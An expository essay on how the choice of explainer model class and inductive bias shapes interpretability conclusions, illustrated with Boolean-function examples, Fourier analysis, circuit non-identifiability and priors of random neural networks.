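# How a model class's inductive bias shapes which explanations seem true

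## Why explaining a model means choosing a class of models

A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network fits a set of examples. Anyone with access can read the weights, but they explain very little by themselves, because large networks have billions of them and no single weight corresponds to a reason for an output. Researchers who want to know why a network produces a given output therefore usually fit a second, simpler model and interpret that model instead. The second model may be a short decision tree that reproduces the network's outputs, or a linear classifier that recovers a grammatical property from the network's activations, the intermediate values between input and output. Analysts also explain datasets this way, by fitting a simple model directly to the data.

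The *target model* is the network or other system being explained, and the *explainer* is the model used to explain it. Every explainer comes from a *model class* (or hypothesis class), the set of functions it could have become, such as all linear functions or all decision trees with at most three questions. An explainer that reproduces the target's outputs is a *surrogate*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that a surrogate can come from a class quite unlike the target's, which is useful because a person can reason with a small tree directly instead of querying a network.

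Explaining a model requires choosing a limited class of models, because the set of all functions includes the target model itself, which fits perfectly but doesn't explain anything. Small classes contain different functions, so two analysts who study the same target can reach different explanations of it. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found such disagreements across 24 datasets among models whose predictions were identical.

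A learning procedure's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it return one function rather than another that fits the data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Part of the bias comes from the model class, which cannot express some functions at all, and part comes from the fitting procedure, which favours some of the functions the class can express over others.

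### Six rows out of eight

Suppose a target model takes three bits as input and returns one bit. The analyst knows its output for six of the eight possible inputs.

| Input | Recorded answer | "Bit 1" | "Majority" | Ridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.68 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 011 | missing | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 100 | missing | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
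| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.46 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.46 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.68 |

One analyst fits a decision tree with a single question. Bit 1 matches the answer on all six rows, while bits 2 and 3 each fail on two, so the explanation is "the answer is bit 1". Another analyst fits an unweighted vote, in which every bit counts equally and only the threshold is free. Only a threshold of two ones fits all six rows, so this explanation is "the majority wins". Neither analyst gets any warning, because each has a perfect score and has searched an entire class and found exactly one member that fits. The two explanations give different answers only on 011 and 100, which are not among the six rows.

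A third analyst fits a linear model with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Code each 0 as −1 and each 1 as +1, and choose the three weights that minimise the squared error over the six rows plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Bits 2 and 3 play the same role in the data, so they share a weight, and setting the derivatives to zero leaves two equations:

(6 + λ)·w₁ + 4·w₂ = 6

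2·w₁ + (4 + λ)·w₂ = 2

With λ = 6 the weights are about 0.46 for bit 1 and 0.11 for each of the others. With no penalty they are 1, 0 and 0, which is the tree's rule. Bits 2 and 3 pick up weight under a penalty because each agrees with the answer on four of the six rows, and the penalty is greater for one large weight than for a smaller one combined with small weights on the other bits. As λ grows, the ratio of w₁ to w₂ falls towards three to one but never reaches it. The score on 011 is −2/(λ + 2), so the ridge model's answer matches bit 1 on the missing rows at every penalty, though the margin shrinks as λ grows. The model therefore gives the same answer as the tree on every row. But people who use linear explainers read the weights, and the weights at λ = 6 suggest a third explanation of the same six rows, in which all three bits matter and bit 1 matters about four times as much as either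 of the others.

The single-question tree cannot express the majority rule. A tree allowed three questions can express every function of three bits, including majority, but a standard tree-growing procedure would still return bit 1, because the first question separates the six rows perfectly and the procedure stops there. The explanation is the same, but it now comes from a preference within the class rather than a limit of the class. This distinction has several names in machine learning. Gordon and desJardins separate representational from procedural bias. Turney (1994), in *Technical Note*, separates exclusive from preferential bias, and remarks that his pair describes how a learner behaves and theirs how it is built. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases from soft biases and argues for the soft kind. For example, a polynomial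 with many powers, and a larger penalty on each higher power, will fit a straight line when the data are straight and bend only when they are not. This seems like good advice for prediction, but it has a drawback for explanation, because a preference is harder to notice than a limit when the class, like the three-question tree, can express every rival explanation.

An analyst needs some bias to make any guess about a new case. Of the 256 functions of three bits, four fit the six rows: the two above, "bit 1 and at least one other", and "bit 1, or both of the others". Mitchell argues, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts, that consistency with the data never selects among such functions, so a learner that refuses to go beyond consistency can only repeat the rows it already has. The same work cautions that a biased guess is not necessarily better than no guess. If the target is bit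 1, for example, the majority rule is wrong on both missing rows. Averaged over all four possible completions of the table, each rule gets one of the two missing rows right, which is a small example of the "no-free-lunch" theorems that Gordon and desJardins discuss.

### An explanation as the answer to a stated task

The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the six-row case exactly. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions appeared to respond to emotion because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a surrogate chosen for a task, and defining the task by three things.

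The first ingredient is a distribution over queries, written μ. A query can concern observation (what does the network output on this input?) or intervention (what would it output if someone forced this activation to a given value?). Next comes the set of admissible explanations, written E, which is the model class. Last is a measure of error, D, that compares the surrogate's answer with the true one. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

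L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, answer of e to q)

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. Familiar methods are special cases of this definition. For a linear *probe*, the classifier that recovers a property from activations, the queries are observational, E is the set of linear maps, and the loss is a classification loss. For a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour, E is a set of subgraphs, and the queries concern what the network outputs when the researcher disables everything outside the subgraph.

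A task is *identifiable* when exactly one member of E has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that the analyst declared unimportant in advance. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term *equivalence class* for the hypotheses that no available evidence can tell apart. Suppose μ covers the six recorded rows and D counts errors. The task is identifiable if E contains only single-question trees, in which case the answer is bit 1, or only votes, in which case the answer is majority. If E contains both kinds of model, the task is not identifiable, and the analyst should report both answers.

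An analyst can therefore obtain a unique explanation by admitting fewer candidates. *The Dead Salmons* accepts this, and holds that a combination of μ, E and D can be correct only relative to a purpose. People can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so there is good reason to keep E small. The paper asks researchers to declare the restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. Those who believe that a network really implements one particular algorithm should have no objection, because they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

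### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons* sorts the known failures of interpretability into four kinds, which call for different repairs.

Estimation error is the variation that comes from limited data, random seeds and arbitrary settings. Turney encountered it in a factory where process engineers were using decision trees to find the causes of low yield. The engineers lost confidence when new batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, even though the trees predicted well. Turney traces some of this instability to correlated attributes. If two measurements rise and fall together, the tree-growing procedure may pick one in one sample and the other in the next. Larger samples and ordinary statistical care reduce estimation error.

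Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. If the target computes the majority and μ weights all eight rows equally, every single-question tree errs on at least two rows, so the class's lowest achievable risk, or *residual risk*, is 0.25. Reporting this figure gives readers a fair idea of whether the class was suitable. However, the figure depends on the queries, and it falls to zero if they cover only the six recorded rows.

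Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they do for the two analysts. It can look like a shortage of data, and sometimes it is one. More data from μ will eventually separate the explanations if the rows 011 and 100 have not come up yet, but no amount will if those rows have zero probability under μ.

The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If altering the activations changes the refusal rate, that supports the stronger claim that the alteration has this effect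 under the conditions tested, but still not the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Comparing the model with randomly weighted networks can expose many such mismatches. *The Dead Salmons* regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because neither better statistics nor a random baseline removes it.

### Too little evidence, or too many causes

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose among the candidates, as with the six rows. *The Dead Salmons* associates it mainly with methods that predict, such as probes. The other is *overdetermination*, where the target contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene.

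The paper works through a very small overdetermined network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A candidate circuit is a subset of the two nodes, and it passes if setting every node outside it to 0 leaves the output unchanged for both values of X. {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, because either node alone reproduces X. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

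Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves both {A} and {B}. Since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. A better test is to change one node directly. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} omits A and predicts 0. {A} fails in the same way when B is forced to 1. Only {A, B} gives the correct output for every query, and the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

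A narrower model class reduces underspecification, and richer queries reduce overdetermination. Adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. It is obvious which intervention to try in this toy network, but finding the right family of interventions is an open problem in a large one, where a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts.

Real networks show this ambiguity, though how much it matters is disputed. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate explanation for small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises their results: each network had several error-free circuits, each circuit had several interpretations, and these numbers grew dramatically with the size of the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pre-trained language models from three families and tests every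 subset of the neurons that a standard demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this ambiguity changes a written explanation. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings already used in published implementations. Just under half yielded a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour is computed and how widely it is spread. Two statements drawn at random conflicted 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The choice of model class did not cause the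 disagreement, because every circuit came from the same class, subgraphs of one network. The evaluation metric had the largest influence of any setting, but fixing it still left 59.4% of pairs in conflict.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a milder reading. In Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it finds circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, so discovery may merely sample from a set of equivalent circuits. Mahale tested this possibility on his own circuits and found their functional agreement close to chance. However, one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis settings, and Mahale's covers one model and one task. His circuits conflicted in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random subgraphs of the same size, so they carry some information about the network, but not enough to single out one explanation.

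### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule separates the contribution of the data from the contribution of the analyst. For the two explanations of the six rows it reads:

P(bit 1 | data) / P(majority | data) = [P(data | bit 1) / P(data | majority)] × [P(bit 1) / P(majority)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two explanations fit the data. Both predict all six answers correctly, so both give the data probability 1, or (1 − ε)⁶ if each recorded answer has a small chance ε of being wrong. Either way the factor equals 1, so the odds after seeing the data equal the prior odds. More copies of the same six rows would not change them.

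A model class is a prior of this kind. It assigns probability zero to every function outside the class and divides all the probability among its members. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call the set of functions a model can represent its support, and treat the spread of probability over that support separately. The single-question tree gives majority a prior of zero, and the unweighted vote gives bit 1 a prior of zero. The ridge penalty excludes no weights, but corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around zero for each weight, which narrows as the penalty grows.

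The data favour both single-question trees and votes over the class of all 256 functions, by eight to one, but do not favour either of these two narrow classes over the other. The Bayesian test is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a function drawn at random from a class would produce the recorded answers. There are eight distinct single-question trees (two constants, three bits and three negated bits) and eight distinct votes, if the negation of a vote counts as a vote. Exactly one member of each narrow class fits, so with equal weight on every member both classes score 1/8. Four of the 256 functions in the unrestricted class fit, so it scores 4/256, or 1/64.

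Appealing to simplicity runs into the same difficulty. "Bit 1" is simple because it depends on a single input, while "Majority" is simple because it treats all inputs alike, without having to specify which ones count. Fourier analysis can quantify such notions of simplicity, but it doesn't determine which to prefer. *The Dead Salmons* treats simplicity as a legitimate prior but notes that it often fails to single out one explanation.

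Either missing row would help distinguish bit 1 from majority. Suppose an analyst starts at nine to one in favour of bit 1, allows a 5% chance that any recorded answer is wrong, and then sees that 011 gives 1. The new row favours majority by nineteen to one, raising its probability from 10% to about 68%. With both rows, the ridge weights become 0.57, 0 and 0 if the target is bit 1, or 0.29 each if it is majority. But a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and Wilson and Izmailov warn that a model whose support excludes the truth will converge on a wrong answer as evidence accumulates. Even with all eight rows of a majority target, the best single-question tree still gives one bit as the explanation. The three bits fit equally well, so which one appears in the tree depends on arbitrary details of the fitting procedure.

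## Measuring what each class counts as simple

"Bit 1" and "majority" are simple in different senses, which the analysis of Boolean functions defines precisely. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one bit or, more generally, a real number. In his textbook, O'Donnell (2021) starts from the fact that every such function can be written as a polynomial in its input bits, and derives the function's properties from the coefficients.

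### Functions as sums of parities

We code each 0 as −1 and each 1 as +1, as in the ridge example. The product of any set of coded bits is called a *parity*. It is always −1 or +1, and flipping any one bit in the set reverses it. The parity of two bits, x₁x₂, is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ, so it is their exclusive-or (XOR) with the sign reversed. A single bit is also a parity, as is the product of no bits, which is the constant 1. With n bits there are 2ⁿ subsets, and so 2ⁿ parities.

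Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, and only one set of weights works. This sum is the function's *Fourier expansion*:

f(x) = sum over all subsets S of f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

Here χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, and the number f̂(S) is the *Fourier coefficient* of f on S. We can build the expansion row by row. For example, the product (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2 equals 1 on the row 110 and 0 on the other seven. To get f, we multiply each row's product by the value of f on that row and add the results. Multiplying out the brackets then gives a weighted sum of parities.

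Different parities are uncorrelated, in that the product of two of them averages zero over all 2ⁿ inputs. It follows that f̂(S) is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x). If f outputs only −1 and +1, this is the share of inputs on which f equals the parity minus the share on which it does not. Three-bit majority equals bit 1 on six rows of eight, so its coefficient on bit 1 is (6 − 2)/8, or ½. It equals the product of all three bits only on 000 and 111, so that coefficient is (2 − 6)/8, or −½. The constant and the three pairs get zero, which leaves:

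majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

*Parseval's identity* states that the squared coefficients add up to the average of f², which is 1 for any function with outputs −1 and +1. Majority has four squared coefficients of ¼ each. If we leave out the constant term, the squared coefficients add up to the variance of f, and each one is the amount of variance its parity contributes. A linear model can use only the constant and the single bits. Because parities are uncorrelated, the linear model with the lowest squared error keeps f's coefficients on those terms and drops the rest. For majority it is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃, which captures three quarters of the variance. A linear model captures all the variance of a single-bit function and none of the variance of XOR, for which the best linear approximation is the constant 0.

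The sign of ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ matches majority on all eight rows, so an analyst who scores by classification would report a perfect fit. An analyst who scores the same three weights by squared error would report that a linear explainer misses a quarter of the target's behaviour.

The *degree* of a function is the size of the largest subset with a non-zero coefficient. It is 1 for a single bit, 2 for XOR and 3 for majority. The two rival answers to the six-row example have different spectra, since "bit 1" has a non-zero coefficient on one parity and majority on four. The coefficients also show how often the two rules differ. The average of f · g over all inputs equals the sum of the products of their matching coefficients, which here is 1 × ½ = ½. This average is the fraction of rows where the rules agree minus the fraction where they disagree, so they disagree on a quarter of the rows, namely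 011 and 100.

All of this requires the full table. On the six recorded rows, x₁ equals x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, so an expansion with no separate term for bit 1 fits the data equally well. If an analyst can query the target on random inputs, estimating one coefficient is easy. O'Donnell shows that on the order of 1/ε² samples give an accuracy of ε, however many input bits there are. But a function of 30 bits has more than a billion coefficients, so the analyst has to decide which ones to look for.

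### Sensitivity and noise

The *influence* of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output, for an input drawn uniformly at random. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients on all subsets that contain the bit. In three-bit majority, flipping bit 1 changes the output when the other two bits differ, which happens half the time. The formula also gives ½, with ¼ from x₁ and ¼ from x₁x₂x₃.

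*Average sensitivity* is the sum of the influences, or the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. Each squared coefficient enters the sum once for every bit in its subset:

average sensitivity = sum over all subsets S of |S| · f̂(S)²

The average sensitivity of three-bit majority is 3 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5. A direct count gives the same answer, since no single flip changes the output on 000 or 111, and flipping either of two bits changes it on each of the other six rows. A single-bit function has average sensitivity 1, two-bit XOR has 2, and the parity of n bits has n, the highest possible value.

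*Noise stability* measures the effect of disturbing all the bits at once. The noise keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a random one. The noise stability of f is the average product of its outputs on the original and noisy inputs, which equals the sum of ρ^|S| · f̂(S)². At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.9 for a single bit, about 0.86 for three-bit majority and 0.81 for XOR. Each additional bit in a parity multiplies that parity's contribution by ρ, so the contribution shrinks exponentially with the number of bits that interact.

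A *k-junta* is a function that depends on at most k of its input variables. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) notes that a k-junta has average sensitivity of at most k, and that the parity of k bits reaches this maximum. Friedgut's junta theorem gives a partial converse. A function with low average sensitivity agrees with some junta on most inputs, although the number of variables in that junta may be exponential in the average sensitivity.

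With these measures one can compare the four rules that fit the six rows.

| Rule | Degree | Parities with non-zero coefficients | Leaves in the smallest tree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Bit 1 and at least one other | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Bit 1, or both of the others | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.25 |

"Bit 1" is the simplest rule in every column. But suppose the answer for row 011 turns out to be 1, which eliminates "bit 1" and "bit 1 and at least one other". An analyst who prefers few parities now chooses majority, and one who prefers small trees or low sensitivity chooses "bit 1, or both of the others". These rules give different answers on the last missing row, so the choice of measure determines the prediction as well as the explanation.

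Average sensitivity and noise stability can also disagree. The majority of 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, while the parity of five bits has 5, so the parity is simpler by that measure. But at ρ = 0.9 the majority has a noise stability of about 0.7 and the parity 0.59, which makes the majority simpler. O'Donnell explains that this happens because majority's average sensitivity grows like √n as the number of bits n grows, yet nearly all of its variance stays on parities of bounded size.

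Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that noise stability is a better measure for language models than average sensitivity. For inputs of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), they calculated from Friedgut's theorem that up to 1,024 tokens could be influential, which is more than the input contains, but they found 5 to 10. For the model RoBERTa, average sensitivity bounds the share of the squared coefficients on parities of 15 or more inputs at 19%, and noise stability lowers that bound to 2%. The tighter bound is a good reason to prefer noise stability for bounding large interactions, but it doesn't make it the right measure of what a person finds simple.

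### What four functions cost in four classes

A *linear threshold* function outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A *DNF* (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of ANDs, such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)", and resembles the rules people write for one another. The table gives the complexity of four functions in these two classes, in decision trees and in the parity basis. In the parity basis, complexity is the number of non-zero coefficients. Every function except the single bit depends on five bits.

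| Function | Linear threshold | Decision tree | DNF | Parity basis | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 weight | depth 1, 2 leaves | 1 AND | 1 parity | 1 |
| AND | 5 equal weights and a constant | depth 5, 6 leaves | 1 AND | 32 parities | 0.31 |
| Majority | 5 equal weights | depth 5, 20 leaves | 10 ANDs | 16 parities | 1.88 |
| Parity | impossible | depth 5, 32 leaves | 16 ANDs | 1 parity | 5 |

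Apart from the single bit, which is simple in every class, how functions rank by complexity depends on the class. Parity is the most complex function for a tree or a DNF but among the simplest in the parity basis, where AND is the most complex. Majority is no more complex than AND as a threshold function, but a DNF needs a separate term for every smallest group of bits that forms a majority. For nine bits, that takes 126 terms.

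A threshold function cannot compute parity. If the sign of a + bx₁ + cx₂ equalled x₁x₂, the sum would have to be positive at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives a > 0. But the sum would also have to be negative at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which gives a < 0. The same contradiction arises for larger parities, because fixing all but two of their bits leaves x₁x₂ or its negation. A DNF can express parity, but every AND has to include every bit, since flipping an omitted bit would change the parity without changing the AND. The DNF therefore needs one AND for each of the 16 rows with output 1.

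Average sensitivity, shown in the last column, can mislead. AND has a lower average sensitivity than a single bit because it outputs 0 on 31 of the 32 rows, so an analyst who minimises average sensitivity will favour functions whose output rarely changes. The number of parities a function needs also depends on how exactly they must represent it. Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, distinguishes a function's exact Fourier expansion from a weighted sum of parities that only has to have the right sign. Five-bit majority needs 16 parities for the exact expansion and five to get the sign right.

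### Trees that exist and trees that greedy growth finds

A decision tree of depth d has a Fourier expansion of degree at most d, with at most 4^d terms. The path to a leaf has at most d questions, and an input reaches the leaf if it matches the path's answer to each one. For each answer, a factor, (1 + xᵢ)/2 or (1 − xᵢ)/2, equals 1 if the input matches it and 0 if it does not. The product of these factors is therefore 1 for inputs that reach the leaf and 0 for all others. Multiplied out, it contains at most 2^d parities, each of at most d bits. The tree's output is the sum, over leaves, of the leaf's value times this product. Adding these terms cannot create a larger parity, which gives the bound on degree, and the tree has at most 2^d leaves, which gives the bound on the number of terms.

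This bounds a tree explainer's error before anyone fits the tree. A depth-d tree puts no weight on parities of more than d bits, so its squared error is at least the sum of the target's squared coefficients on those parities. For three-bit majority and trees of depth 2, the bound is a quarter of the variance, though the best such tree leaves half the variance unexplained. The converse of the theorem is false, because a function of degree d can require a tree deeper than d. For example, checking whether three bits are not all equal is a function of degree 2, but a tree needs depth 3 to compute it, because the third bit still matters when the first two are equal.

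A function can also have a small tree that the usual procedures will not find. XOR has a perfect tree with two levels and four leaves. Searching all trees is computationally infeasible, so the usual procedures are greedy and add one question at a time. CART, for example, chooses at each node the input with the highest squared correlation with the output, among the cases that reach the node. If the target is x₁x₂, every input, including bits 1 and 2, has zero correlation with it until the tree has split on one of those two bits, so CART splits more or less at random until then. With 1,000 inputs and about 1,000 samples, a branch can contain roughly ten questions before the samples run out, and ten random questions include bit 1 or bit 2 only about 2% of the time.

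In the *staircase* function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, by contrast, only x₁ correlates with the output at the root, so the tree splits on it. Where x₁ = +1, the function becomes 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, and x₂ now correlates with the output. Where x₂ = +1 as well, the function is 2 + x₃. Unlike in XOR, each split exposes the next relevant input, even though the staircase contains a three-way interaction and XOR only a two-way one.

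Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove a theorem that formalizes this contrast for uniformly random bits. Their condition is the *merged staircase property*, which holds if the subsets of bits with non-zero coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, although it has no two-bit term and so fails the stricter staircase condition. Majority also has the property, but XOR does not.

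Suppose the target depends on s of d inputs. If it lacks the property, greedy trees have substantial error unless the number of samples is exponential in d. If it has the property, about 2^s · log d samples are enough, barring special coincidences among the coefficients. A tree that minimises error over the entire class needs only about that many samples whether or not the property holds. The greedy search therefore causes the difference, so this is a procedural bias. Random forests have the same weakness because they average many greedy trees.

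Greedy growth can still need many samples when the target barely satisfies the condition. The function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the merged staircase property for every non-zero α, but Tan and colleagues show that greedy growth needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples, or 10,000 if α is 0.01. Explanations built on greedy trees are therefore a good choice when interactions among many inputs come with interactions among fewer of them, as *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports for language models. When the target contains a bare XOR, these explanations are likely to attribute the output to irrelevant inputs. The poor fit shows that something is wrong, but an analyst could easily conclude that the class is too small and fit a deeper tree by the same procedure.

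### Parities or ANDs

Every Boolean function can be written as a unique weighted sum of parities, and also as a unique weighted sum of ANDs. If the inputs take the values 0 and 1, an AND is the product of some of them, because the product is 1 only when all of its factors are 1. These ANDs form the *Möbius basis*. Butler and colleagues cite explanation methods that rely on sparsity in this basis, as well as methods that rely on sparsity in the parity basis.

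The AND of k bits is a single term in the Möbius basis. Substituting yᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2 converts it to the parity basis, where it has 2^k terms, each with a coefficient of 1/2^k. The parity of k bits is a single term in the parity basis, and substituting xᵢ = 2yᵢ − 1 expands it into 2^k Möbius terms with alternating signs and coefficients as large as 2^k. At ten bits, each function has one term in its own basis and 1,024 in the other.

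Majority shows what this does to an explanation. In the Möbius basis it is:

majority = y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃ − 2y₁y₂y₃

This expansion has no single-bit terms, so an analyst who reads it would say that no bit has any effect alone and that the effects come from pairs. The parity expansion leads to the opposite explanation, since it attributes three quarters of the variance to single bits and none to pairs. Both explanations are correct, because a coefficient means something different in each basis. Möbius coefficients describe the effect of switching on bits from a baseline of all zeros, and switching on one bit of 000 doesn't change the output. A bit's parity coefficient averages its effect over all settings of the other bits, and the bit determines the output in half of those settings.

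Degree is the same in both bases, since substituting between xᵢ and yᵢ cannot create or remove the largest products. But degree can change with the arithmetic. O'Donnell (2012) points out in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that parity is the sum of its bits if 1 + 1 = 0. Parity has degree 1 in that arithmetic, but over the real numbers it has the highest degree possible for a function on the same bits.

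Some researchers treat one basis as privileged, as Pavlov does in calling the parity coefficients "ground truth features". But the Möbius coefficients are just as exact and well defined, and inspecting the function can't settle which to choose. More generally, if two functions output 1 on the same number of rows, some relabelling of the rows turns one into the other. Swapping the labels 011 and 100, for example, exchanges "bit 1" and "majority". A measure of simplicity that ignored labels would have to score these two functions equally, so any measure that separates them depends on a choice of coordinates. No ranking by simplicity is neutral between model classes, because each class makes some coordinates and combinations easy to represent and others hard.

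One can answer that inputs usually come with natural variables. For example, a patient's age is a more sensible variable than the XOR of age group and blood type. This defends measures computed on meaningful inputs fairly well, but it is a weaker defence for measures computed on a network's internal activations, where the analyst is often trying to find the meaningful variables.

### How far the standard measures agree

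A stronger reply is that many of the standard measures are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a polynomial in any of the others. One of these is *maximum* sensitivity, the largest number of single-bit flips that change the output on any one input. Nisan and Szegedy asked whether it is polynomially related to *block sensitivity*, which counts disjoint groups of bits such that flipping any one whole group changes the output. Almost thirty years later, Huang (2019) proved in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* that maximum sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree, which implies that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of maximum sensitivity. Block sensitivity was already known to be polynomially related to degree and to the depth of the shallowest decision tree, so all four measures are polynomially related.

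This makes the choice of measure less arbitrary. Suppose a target with a thousand input bits has a maximum sensitivity of 2. By Huang's theorem its degree is at most 4, and by a theorem in O'Donnell's textbook a two-valued function of degree 4 depends on at most 32 inputs. A target that is very simple by one of these measures therefore can't be very complex by another.

But the result does not cover average sensitivity or the number of terms or leaves. As the number of bits in an AND grows, its average sensitivity approaches zero while its degree keeps rising. The AND and the parity of k bits both have degree k, tree depth k and maximum sensitivity k, so these measures cannot distinguish them, although parity requires counting and anybody can state and apply AND at a glance. All the measures in the theorem use the same input coordinates, so relabelling the rows can change all of them together.

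Even where two measures are polynomially related, they can rank two candidates in opposite orders. For example, one function splits nine bits into three groups of three, checks whether each group contains both a 0 and a 1, and then applies the same check to the three results. This function has degree 4, but a decision tree needs depth 9 to compute it. The parity of five bits has degree 5 and depth 5. The nine-bit function is therefore simpler than the parity by degree but more complex by tree depth. Differences of this size matter for explanation because a person may be able to follow five questions but not nine.

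## Which functions neural networks themselves prefer

No measure of simplicity is neutral, but a target model may tend to learn functions that are simple by one measure rather than another. An analyst who knew the target's own inductive bias could judge whether a simple explanation of it is likely to be correct.

### Random weights as a prior

The bias of an untrained network is easy to measure when the inputs are short bit strings. Researchers fix the architecture, draw every weight at random, run the network on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n, and record which Boolean function it computes. They repeat this many times, and the share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f). Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so P(f) is the share of settings that compute f. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple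 functions* (2018) introduced this way of studying networks. The "parameter-function map" in its title is the correspondence between weights and functions.

In *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) calculated part of this prior exactly for the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Suppose the perceptron has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

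The two-bit case shows why. Suppose the weight on the first bit is larger in magnitude. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 on 01, 10 and 11. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 on 10 and 11. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 only on 01, and if neither is positive, it never outputs 1. These four sign patterns are equally likely and give four different numbers of 1s, whatever the sizes of the weights. The proof extends this to n bits.

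The result favours functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, because few functions share the probability assigned to each of those counts. On seven bits, the constant 0 function has a prior probability of 1/128. Seven functions output 1 on exactly one input, and together they also have a probability of 1/128. Far more functions output 1 on about half the inputs, so each of those is much less likely. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1. They also drew 100 million sets of weights for seven-bit networks and found that the highest probability any function reached was lower for functions whose truth tables were harder to compress. Adding layers strengthened the bias towards constant functions.

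"Bit 1" and "majority" both output 1 on half the rows, so the entropy bias favors neither, but the distribution of the weights can still favor one. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, a three-input perceptron computes a single bit or its negation when the absolute value of one weight exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other two. Otherwise it computes a majority vote, possibly with some bits negated. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, "bit 1" has a prior of 1/12 and "majority" 1/16. If they are Gaussian, the priors are about 0.108 and 0.044. This perceptron can compute no other function that fits the six rows, so an analyst who redrew the weights until it fitted them would get "bit 1" 57% of the time with uniform weights and 71% with Gaussian ones.

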